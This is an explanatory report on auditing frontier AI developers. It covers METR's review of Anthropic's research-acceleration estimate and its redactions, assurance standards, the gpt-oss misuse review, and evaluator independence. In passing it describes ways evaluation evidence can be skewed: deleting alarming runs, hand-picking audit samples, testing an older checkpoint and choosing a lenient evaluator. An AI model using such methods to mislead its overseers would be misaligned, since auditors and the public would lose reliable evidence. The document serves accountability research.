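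METR based its overall judgment on more than the index, and the team was not unanimous. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result someone can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even an exact measurement of pace would not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the company could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

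Anthropic's staff reached no consensus in their interviews with METR. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Suppose the pace at which Anthropic improves its models has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so Anthropic would be improving its models twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would today without AI. Its policy calls for both comparisons, so a modest change in the 80 per cent guess could alter the verdict even if everyone agreed on the benchmarks.

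Anthropic has had trouble documenting this kind of attribution before. When Claude Mythos Preview proved far more capable than its predecessors earlier in 2026, the company credited human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reproduces Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the research was sensitive.

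By August, Anthropic was describing a larger role for AI. Zinner quotes the risk report, in which Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but called its own models "a key factor" in the faster trends continuing afterwards. METR and Anthropic broadly agreed on this point but differed over how close the total had come to two.

### Three wordings of one estimate

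Anthropic published its risk report in August, a document of 186 pages by the count of Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes. It also gave the public its answer on acceleration. Brinsa sets that answer beside the private version and METR's later calculation:

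| Who wrote it | Where | What it says about the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic | Private risk report | The best guess is just under 2 and probably too high, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR | Review of the risk report | One leading indicator in the private report implies a factor of 1.97 |

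These statements are consistent, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public wording would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers could not tell that Anthropic's own figure was within 2 per cent of 2. Nobody can measure the acceleration of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

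Leaving out the uncertainty matters more because Anthropic uses this threshold as an early warning, to prompt preparation while there is still time, and not as a marker of the point of danger. A company that waits until it is sure the pace has doubled will be late, because an acceleration appears in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is finished. The planned response is also largely closer monitoring, stronger security and more testing, so a false alarm would probably do less harm than a missed one. For an early warning, the most important fact in the private report was that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold, and the company left this out of the public version.

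Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It believed its best guess was more likely too high than too low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the review uses. The public conclusion may therefore have been correct. Anthropic also gave METR the private report and let it describe the discrepancy, which is the only reason outsiders know about it.

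METR limited its criticism accordingly. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Quoting only the agreement would make the review sound like an endorsement of Anthropic's report, while quoting only the disagreement would suggest that METR thought the models were dangerous.

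Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, was less cautious about the threshold. In November she read the assessment, which she described as her colleagues' work, alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She was judging the situation in the autumn, after several more months of progress, so her view is compatible with the researchers' doubts about July.

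### What Anthropic removed

Under the redaction terms METR had set out in October, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both publications. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors.

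METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds White later gave the House of Commons committee.

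METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to its conclusions appears in that table or in a note at the relevant point in the text. The evidence it could not share included forecasts of how future models would perform. METR warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

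METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which is one of its most consequential findings. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so an expert who suspects that a chip shortage or slow experiments will soon hold the company back cannot see how METR dealt with that possibility.

METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR's overall estimate of about two is very close to the 1.9 it obtained from the index. METR seems to have trusted that figure over the lower alternatives because of the redacted evidence, and outsiders cannot judge whether that evidence justified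 the choice.

### What readers can check

| Statement | Who made it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Anthropic | Read the wording, but not the full estimate behind it |
| The private report called a factor above 2 plausible | METR, describing Anthropic's document | Trust METR's account |
| One indicator implies 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's private figures | Trust both the figures and the calculation |
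| The index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | Test the trend roughly, using released models |
| AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration | METR, as a subjective guess | Weigh the published reasons, without the redacted ones |
| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | METR | Trust METR's judgment |
| Fuller disclosure would help other developers go faster | Anthropic | Judge whether the reason is plausible, without seeing the details |

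The statements that outsiders can test support METR's conclusion least. A researcher who repeated the benchmark analysis with released models might well find the single jump that Mowshowitz describes. Epoch's public index would not settle this either, because Anthropic's internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Some of the statements that readers have to take on trust are more believable than others. The private wording weakens Anthropic's public claim, so the company had no reason to invent it, and Anthropic could have objected if METR had misquoted it. The benchmark scores are riskier to accept because nobody outside the company has tested the unreleased models. METR's involvement protects readers against a mistaken or self-serving reading of Anthropic's data, but much less against faults in the data.

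### The filing of 10 November

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the same risk to investors in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, it stated that it had met the threshold.

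Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are consistent, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

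The filing also does not prove that the public claim in August was false. That claim described the pace Anthropic had already reached, while the company's policy also counts the pace it expects. But a determination based on expectations is even harder for outsiders to check than one based on benchmark scores, and the evidence METR could not share includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and the latest dated entry on its policy page was still the August risk report.

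## How an auditor checks an evaluation, with a worked example

METR could judge how Anthropic had interpreted its benchmark scores, but it had few ways to check whether the scores were right. An auditor would have to check the scores as well. The usual method is to take a published sentence and trace the number in it back, document by document, to the runs that produced it.

### From a published sentence back to the raw runs

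Six long-standing procedures in financial auditing also apply to AI evaluations: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation, recalculation and reperformance. *AS 1105* describes them. It is the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. IAASB lists the same procedures for assurance on subjects other than financial accounts.

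*Inspection* means examining records, such as the test plan, the run logs, the grading instructions and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Originals are more reliable than copies, so an auditor would ask for the log files as the test software wrote them, not a spreadsheet compiled later. Documents written before the review began are also useful because staff could not have tailored them to the reviewer's questions. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received both existing internal materials and answers to its questions, some written and some given in interviews with key employees.

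*Inquiry* means asking people. Interviews are often the quickest way to learn how a team works, but the PCAOB warns that what a company's staff say is never enough on its own to show that a control is effective. If the head of testing says that two people approve every excluded run, the auditor should pick some excluded runs and look for both names. *Observation* means watching staff do the work, though they may be more careful when watched.

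*Confirmation* is a written reply that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. Here the auditor could ask the evaluator what it found, without going through the developer. Contracts may prevent this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with testers, which bar them from disclosing confidential information, including their own work product. Under such terms, an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to show its logs to an auditor.

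*Recalculation* means recomputing the score from the result of every run. It takes minutes and also lets the auditor see what other ways of counting would have given. *Reperformance* means running some of the tests again. Its results are harder to interpret because a model's answers vary. Suppose an evaluator reports a 31% success rate and the auditor repeats 50 runs. If the reported rate is right, the auditor should expect 15 or 16 successes, but anything from 9 to 22 would be normal. A true rate of 40% would produce about 20, also well inside that range. A small rerun can therefore expose a broken grader or the wrong model, but not a modest misstatement of the rate.

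An auditor who works back from the system card to the data can confirm that evidence exists for what the developer published, but will not find tests the developer left out. To check for omissions, the auditor has to start from a source the test team does not control, such as the usage records of the servers that ran the model, and see whether every run reached the results file.

Auditors also ask for signed statements. The IAASB requires a practitioner to request written confirmation that the people responsible have handed over all the relevant information they know of. If those people refuse, or the practitioner doubts their honesty or competence, the practitioner must reconsider how far to trust everything else they supplied. AI evaluators have begun to use something similar. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5,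 and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such answers are useful where an outsider cannot check for itself, but relying on them still means trusting the developer.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's safety framework commits it to having outsiders test every new model for hacking ability before release, and to adding safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. An auditor can check whether the developer *followed* the framework by comparing the test and release dates, looking up the score and, if it was at least 50%, looking for the safeguards. The answers are in the records, and two competent auditors should agree on them.

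A developer can comply perfectly with a framework whose threshold is far too high, so checking compliance doesn't establish that the framework is adequate. A model that scores 45% might already help criminals do serious damage. The exercises might be puzzles that bear little resemblance to a real company's network, or the safeguards might fail against a determined attacker. To judge any of this, an auditor needs experts in hacking as well as record-keeping, and the experts may disagree.

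Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims, then judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". But while the field lacks agreed criteria, an opinion on adequacy depends heavily on who gives it.

Readers can easily mistake an opinion on compliance for an opinion on safety, so an auditor should state which it is giving. The IAASB lets a practitioner reach separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer followed its testing procedure and state in the same report that it has no opinion on whether the threshold is set at the right level.

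### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor does more work, and different kinds of work, for reasonable assurance than for limited assurance. For limited assurance on a test score, an auditor might interview the test team, compare the score with the previous model's, and read ten run logs. For reasonable assurance, it would also find out how the team controls the recording and grading of runs, test whether those controls work, examine many more runs, and probably repeat some of them.

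An auditor that gives only limited assurance must tell readers that this level is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB also requires the auditor to summarize the work done, because a report that nothing came to the auditor's attention means little if the auditor hardly looked.

For limited assurance, an auditor must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. If it finds signs of a material error, it must keep working until it can confirm or dismiss the suspicion, even though the client paid for the lighter service. Reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

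Criteria must meet the same standard for limited assurance as for reasonable assurance. A developer whose threshold is too vague for reasonable assurance therefore cannot solve the problem by buying limited assurance, which is cheaper.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) adapt these ideas to the companies that build the most capable models. AALs are separate from Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels. At higher AALs, auditors look at more of the company and take less on trust.

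| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information about one system | Most of what the company tells them, including that its practice matches its documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews in several departments | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
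| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any process and all relevant staff | That the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade detection or break well-studied cryptography |

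The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 makes the most difference for checking an evaluation. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one in use, so they can catch a developer that reports only its favourable results, which AAL-1 auditors usually can't. Neither level offers much protection against deliberate fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

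Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

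METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a level. Its length, interviews and access to internal data all suggest AAL-2, but it lacked the reruns that distinguish AAL-2 from AAL-1.

The four AALs do not correspond neatly to the accountants' two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, which describe how sure an auditor is about a particular statement. The AALs also widen the scope from one system to the whole company, because an audit can be right about a flagship product and miss a riskier model that staff use internally. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a model succeeded in 62 of 200 runs without coming close to AAL-3. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

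### Confirmatory assessments

The closest current practice to this is what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls a confirmatory assessment. Outsiders examine how a developer carried out its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The Forum describes three forms. In *replication testing*, assessors rerun important tests. In a *methodology review*, they examine whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure, for example whether hacking exercises require real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving ability. In a *holistic review*, they examine the argument that connects the results to a release decision.

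The Forum acknowledges that each form has limits. Replication requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, which assessors often cannot get. A methodology review will not catch a mistake that appears only when the software runs. Reviewers who examine an argument see how the developer designed its safeguards to work, but not how they perform under stress. An assessment that combined all three would use most of an auditor's procedures. However, the Forum says its report does not cover "broader AI auditing practices", and developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they investigate.

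When assessors replicate tests, they most often choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to extend findings from hand-picked items to the rest.

### The gpt-oss review

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it tested the model for misuse. Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, and a malicious user could then retrain it to make it more dangerous. OpenAI's staff did this malicious fine-tuning themselves to see whether it could push the model past the "High" threshold for biological and chemical or for cyber capability in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

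OpenAI said, plausibly, that it asked for a review instead of independent tests because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run experiments of this kind. According to METR (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. They also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. In auditing terms, the reviewers inspected documents and made inquiries but did not reperform the experiments.

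OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting | Reran all models on a corrected version | Implemented |
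| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing effort per answer | Published this for one test | Implemented |
| State the assumed resources of a poorly equipped attacker | Defined them in its paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
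| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but not where the threshold lies | Partially addressed |

An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, so an error in the fourth, ProtocolQA, could decide whether a model counted as highly capable. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. On the corrected version, gpt-oss-120b scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%).

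METR says OpenAI reported incorporating 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented because it says it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but did not disclose them or its reasons for choosing them. METR could help improve the experiment, but without seeing the thresholds it could not confirm that the result fell below them.

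The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. It published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones, so outsiders can at least dispute them. One reviewer, for instance, wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal.

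The review assessed the quality of the evidence but not the adequacy of the framework. OpenAI did not ask METR whether the reasons for its thresholds were valid, or whether it should release the weights at all. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had it delete a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, which bore on the unresolved question of thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change, but auditors ordinarily compare successive drafts to find where a claim changed.

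### Who checks the evaluators

Nobody yet appears to audit evaluators routinely. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their sense did not exist. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but that review checked a developer, as did the reviews and assessments METR published in 2026. The audits that some new laws will require are also of developers.

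Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could give a second team the same access as the first to see whether both reach the same conclusion, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. One obstacle is that few people have the skills, and those best able to find fault with an evaluator's work are mostly other evaluators. In autumn 2025, for example, METR listed gpt-oss-120b among the models whose capabilities it had measured, and listed the methodology review of the same model among its other recent work.

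### An invented example: "below our 50% danger threshold"

This example is invented. A developer's safety framework classes a model as dangerous in cybersecurity if it "solves 50% of expert-level exercises". Before a release, an outside evaluator gives the model 40 exercises and runs each one five times. The developer then writes in its system card: "An outside evaluator found the model to be below our 50% danger threshold." The developer hires an auditor to examine that sentence.

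The auditor first checks the arithmetic. The evaluator's results file has 200 rows, one per run, and 62 of them are successes. That gives 31%, which matches the evaluator's report, so the sentence would pass if the auditor checked only the arithmetic.

Next, the auditor compares the results file with the run logs. In 20 runs, the test software crashed before the model had finished, and the evaluator entered these as failures. Without them, the model succeeded in 62 of 180 runs, or 34%. Counting them as failures lowered the rate to 31%, which made the model look slightly less capable. But even if all 20 crashed runs had succeeded, the rate would have been 82 of 200, or 41%, which is still below 50%.

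The auditor then sorts the results by exercise and finds that the model solved 22 of the 40 at least once, or 55%, which is above the threshold. The developer's phrase "solves 50% of expert-level exercises" could mean success on a single attempt or on at least one of five attempts, and the framework does not specify which.

Crashes and chance both affect the higher measure more than the single-attempt rate. If some of the crashes fell on the 18 exercises that the model never solved, the true count could be above 22. With 22 of 40 exercises solved, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so the test could not establish which side of the threshold the model was on even if everyone agreed to use this measure. The interval around the single-attempt rate of 31% reaches only about 46%, even if the auditor cautiously treats the five runs of an exercise as a single observation.

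Finally, the auditor compares version identifiers. The hash in the evaluator's access record belongs to a checkpoint from early March. The released model has a different hash and dates from three weeks later, after further training, so the evaluator never tested the model that customers are using.

| Problem | Records that expose it | Who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs counted as failures | Run logs, compared with the results file | The evaluator, which should have repeated or excluded them and stated its rule |
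| No agreed measure | The framework, compared with the results for each exercise | The developer, which wrote the threshold; the evaluator also reported one measure without mentioning the other |
| Released checkpoint newer than the tested one | Version identifiers in the access record and the release record | The developer, which knew about both versions and wrote "the model" |

The developer may not have known that any runs had crashed, and it could reasonably have relied on the evaluator to report that, but it has no such excuse for the checkpoint. If the evaluator's report named the version it tested, the evaluator did its part, and the developer left that detail out when it wrote the summary.

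The IAASB gives the auditor four possible conclusions. An *unmodified* conclusion means the statement is right in all material respects. A *qualified* conclusion accepts the statement "except for" a particular matter. An *adverse* conclusion rejects it. A *disclaimer* means the auditor reaches no conclusion, because it could not get enough evidence and its doubts are too far-reaching for a qualification.

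If the crashes were the only problem, the auditor could still issue an unmodified conclusion, because they do not change the verdict on the measure the evaluator used. The auditor would note the error and ask for a correction. The missing measure is more serious, because without a suitable criterion readers can interpret any conclusion as they like.

The checkpoint affects two questions. Most people will read the sentence as a report that an outside evaluator tested the released model and found it below the threshold. No evaluator did, so the auditor can reject that claim. Nobody has measured whether the released model is below the threshold, so the auditor has no evidence either way.

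The auditor should therefore issue an adverse conclusion on the sentence as printed and add that it cannot determine how capable the released model is. A qualified conclusion would be too generous, because making exceptions for both the measure and the model would leave nothing of the claim. Another auditor might prefer a disclaimer because nobody can test a claim against an undefined threshold, but neither auditor could endorse the claim.

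The developer could still obtain an unmodified conclusion by replacing the sentence with something like this:

> An outside evaluator tested an earlier version of this model, but not the released version, on 40 exercises. The model succeeded in 62 of 180 completed runs (34%) and solved 22 exercises at least once in up to five attempts (55%). Our framework does not specify which figure to compare with the 50% threshold.

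An auditor could give reasonable assurance on this text if it had traced enough runs to their logs, repeated some of them, checked the number of runs against the server records, and obtained signed statements that there were no others. If it had only conducted interviews and redone the calculation, it could give limited assurance at most. Neither conclusion would cover whether the model is safe or whether 50% is a sensible threshold. Few developers would want to publish such a paragraph, and the better remedy is to choose the measure first and then repeat the test on the released checkpoint.

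### How many records to sample

In the example, the auditor could read all 200 logs. A larger evaluation may produce many thousands, and a specialist can take hours to check one run properly. Auditors then rely on sampling, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to only part of a set to evaluate some characteristic of the whole set.

The arithmetic is the same as for a model's repeated tries at a task. If a fraction *r* of the records is bad and the auditor draws *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one bad record is

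1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 5% of the records are bad, the chance of drawing at least one of them in 59 draws is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The number of draws needed depends mostly on how rare the bad records are. If 10% are bad, like the 20 crashed runs among the 200, 29 draws are enough for the same 95% chance, but if only 1% are bad, the auditor needs 299. The formula is exact when the auditor could draw the same record twice, and very close when the collection is large. In a small collection, the odds are slightly better when every draw is a different record. If ten of 200 records are bad, 59 different records will include at least one bad one about 97% of the time.

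If a sample of 59 contains no bad records, it is unlikely that 5% or more of all the records are bad, though some still may be. If the auditor finds a bad record, it still has to find the cause and look for others, because the sample was only large enough to detect that there was a problem.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record it reads. If it notices only half of them, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that 59 draws will expose the problem drops to about 78%. PCAOB distinguishes uncertainty due to sampling from uncertainty due to other causes, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling uncertainty. PCAOB gives an automated procedure as one case in which auditors might examine every item. An auditor could have a language model search all the logs for crashes, but someone would then have to check how many the model missed.

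Sampling cannot detect bad records that someone has removed from the archive. Suppose the evaluator ran 260 tests, deleted 60 in which the model did alarmingly well, and archived the other 200. Among the archived records *r* is zero, so the auditor could read all 200 and find nothing wrong. Only a count from another source, such as the developer's server records, would show that 60 were missing. Even that might not help if the developer and the evaluator had agreed to hide the runs.

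The calculation is also worthless when the developer picks the sample, because it assumes the records are chosen at random. An earlier version of PCAOB's sampling standard stated that all items should have an opportunity to be selected, and AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, requires that every unit have a chance of selection. A developer that knows which ten of its 200 records are bad can hand over 59 of the other 190, and the auditor's probability of finding a bad record is then zero, not 95%. The sample can also be skewed without any intent to deceive, because staff who are asked for some typical logs will tend to choose complete and tidy ones and leave out crashed runs.

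An auditor can prevent this by obtaining a numbered list of all the runs, checking its length against the server records, drawing the sample numbers itself, and only then asking for the files. If the developer produces 58 of the 59 files and says it lost the other, the auditor should count the missing file as bad until someone can account for it.

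## Who chooses, pays and hires the checkers

A developer that picks which records an auditor reads can make the audit worthless. The developer usually also picks the auditor or evaluator, and may pay it, decide whether to give it access again, and later hire its staff. Each of these powers can bias a check in the developer's favour even if nobody lies.

### How an honest check becomes a lenient one

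Suppose five honest evaluators would put a model's success rate on hacking exercises at 46, 49, 52, 55 and 58 per cent, because they use different scaffolds and grading rules. Their average of 52 per cent is above the developer's danger threshold of 50. If the developer has read their earlier reports, it knows roughly which evaluator tends to get low scores. It can hire that one and truthfully announce that an independent evaluator measured 46 per cent.

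Payment gives evaluators a reason to make themselves attractive to the developers who choose them. Credit rating agencies that charge the companies they rate face the same temptation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

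The same researchers cite psychological work suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluation involves many close calls, such as whether to discard a suspicious run or whether to describe a risk as "low" or "very low". Evaluators who give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt each time can reach a very different conclusion from evaluators who don't know the client.

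The next round of access matters as much to evaluators that charge nothing as a fee would. METR admitted that its need for good relations with developers had influenced how hard it resisted redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to judge when that is.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on equity is easy to apply, but financial and operational independence is harder to achieve. Anthropic pays Accenture, and METR's embedded staff work on Anthropic's computers and use its models free of charge.

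### When one organisation measures and then reviews

On 5 November METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and a review of what Anthropic had told the public about it. METR did both as part of the same assessment, with no separate auditor between the two. If METR misjudged the benchmark evidence, its review of Anthropic's wording could easily contain the same error, and readers might take the two documents as confirming each other.

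Reviewers who take no measurements can judge whether a developer's reasoning holds together, but they have no evidence of their own to check it against. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed another section of the same risk report in this way, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

Part of the case for letting one organisation both evaluate models and audit the evaluations is that few people can run a good test of a frontier model, and a competent audit of that test needs the same people. Combining the roles also removes a handoff where information gets lost. In the invented audit of the hacking test, the auditor had to compare hashes to discover that the evaluator had tested an early checkpoint, which the evaluator already knew.

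Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If she is right that companies rarely make claims anyone could verify, a separate profession of auditors would have little to audit yet, and the few people with the right skills might do more good by improving the measurements.

The case against combining the roles is that people are bad at finding their own mistakes and have reasons not to look. An evaluator that finds a flaw in its method may have to withdraw published results. METR corrected an error in its time horizons, but outsiders cannot count on every evaluator to do the same. A second team would also have different habits, so it would be less likely to repeat the first team's errors.

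While expertise is scarce, it makes sense to combine the roles, but a second team should still check the measurement by repeating a small part of the work.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators work closely with the people they are supposed to judge, which raises the risk of *capture*, in which overseers come to share the views of those they oversee. They rely on employees to tell them which logs matter and why a strange result is harmless, so they hear the company's explanation first and often. After a few months, a practice that would have alarmed them in the first week may seem normal. Employees can also take longer to answer an evaluator they dislike without breaking any agreement. The current arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell how far this has happened.

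METR's staff are embedded at Anthropic by invitation, as Apollo Research's are at OpenAI. Supporters of embedding sometimes compare it with nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants. But a regulator employs those inspectors, and a plant cannot ask them to leave.

One defence against an embedded team growing lenient is to make some of its work repeatable by outside teams, which then have a chance of noticing the leniency. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But embedding mainly adds private conversations and confidential documents, which outside teams can't check.

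### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators have responded to these problems with AEF-1, a standard and checklist titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators complete the checklist for a particular evaluation, so readers can see how they answered each question.

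Under Section 2.2, an evaluator is independent only if the system provider (the developer) does not exercise organisational or financial control over it. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and includes specific questions about equity stakes and about staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

The open letter of 18 September 2026 covers embedded evaluators and is more demanding. AI Evaluator Forum lists five minimum conditions:

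- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and do not make any reward depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation, and evaluators may publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
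- **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect specified interests.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach unflattering conclusions without facing a retaliatory lawsuit or losing their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees responsible for comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

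More than 100 people had signed at publication, and Transluce later reported more than 200. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result, so it could permit Accenture's contract with Anthropic. Accenture could find it harder to comply with the ban on other significant business, because it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involved Anthropic's models, a damaging report about them could reduce Accenture's sales.

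The signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and name METR, Transluce and SecureBio among its early adopters, but add that far more work is necessary. The evaluators in the Forum have in effect set the standard for their own independence, so it matters how strict that standard is.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed attempt to answer that question is Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which traces money and staff around the Forum's twelve member organisations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would react to the same arrangement if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

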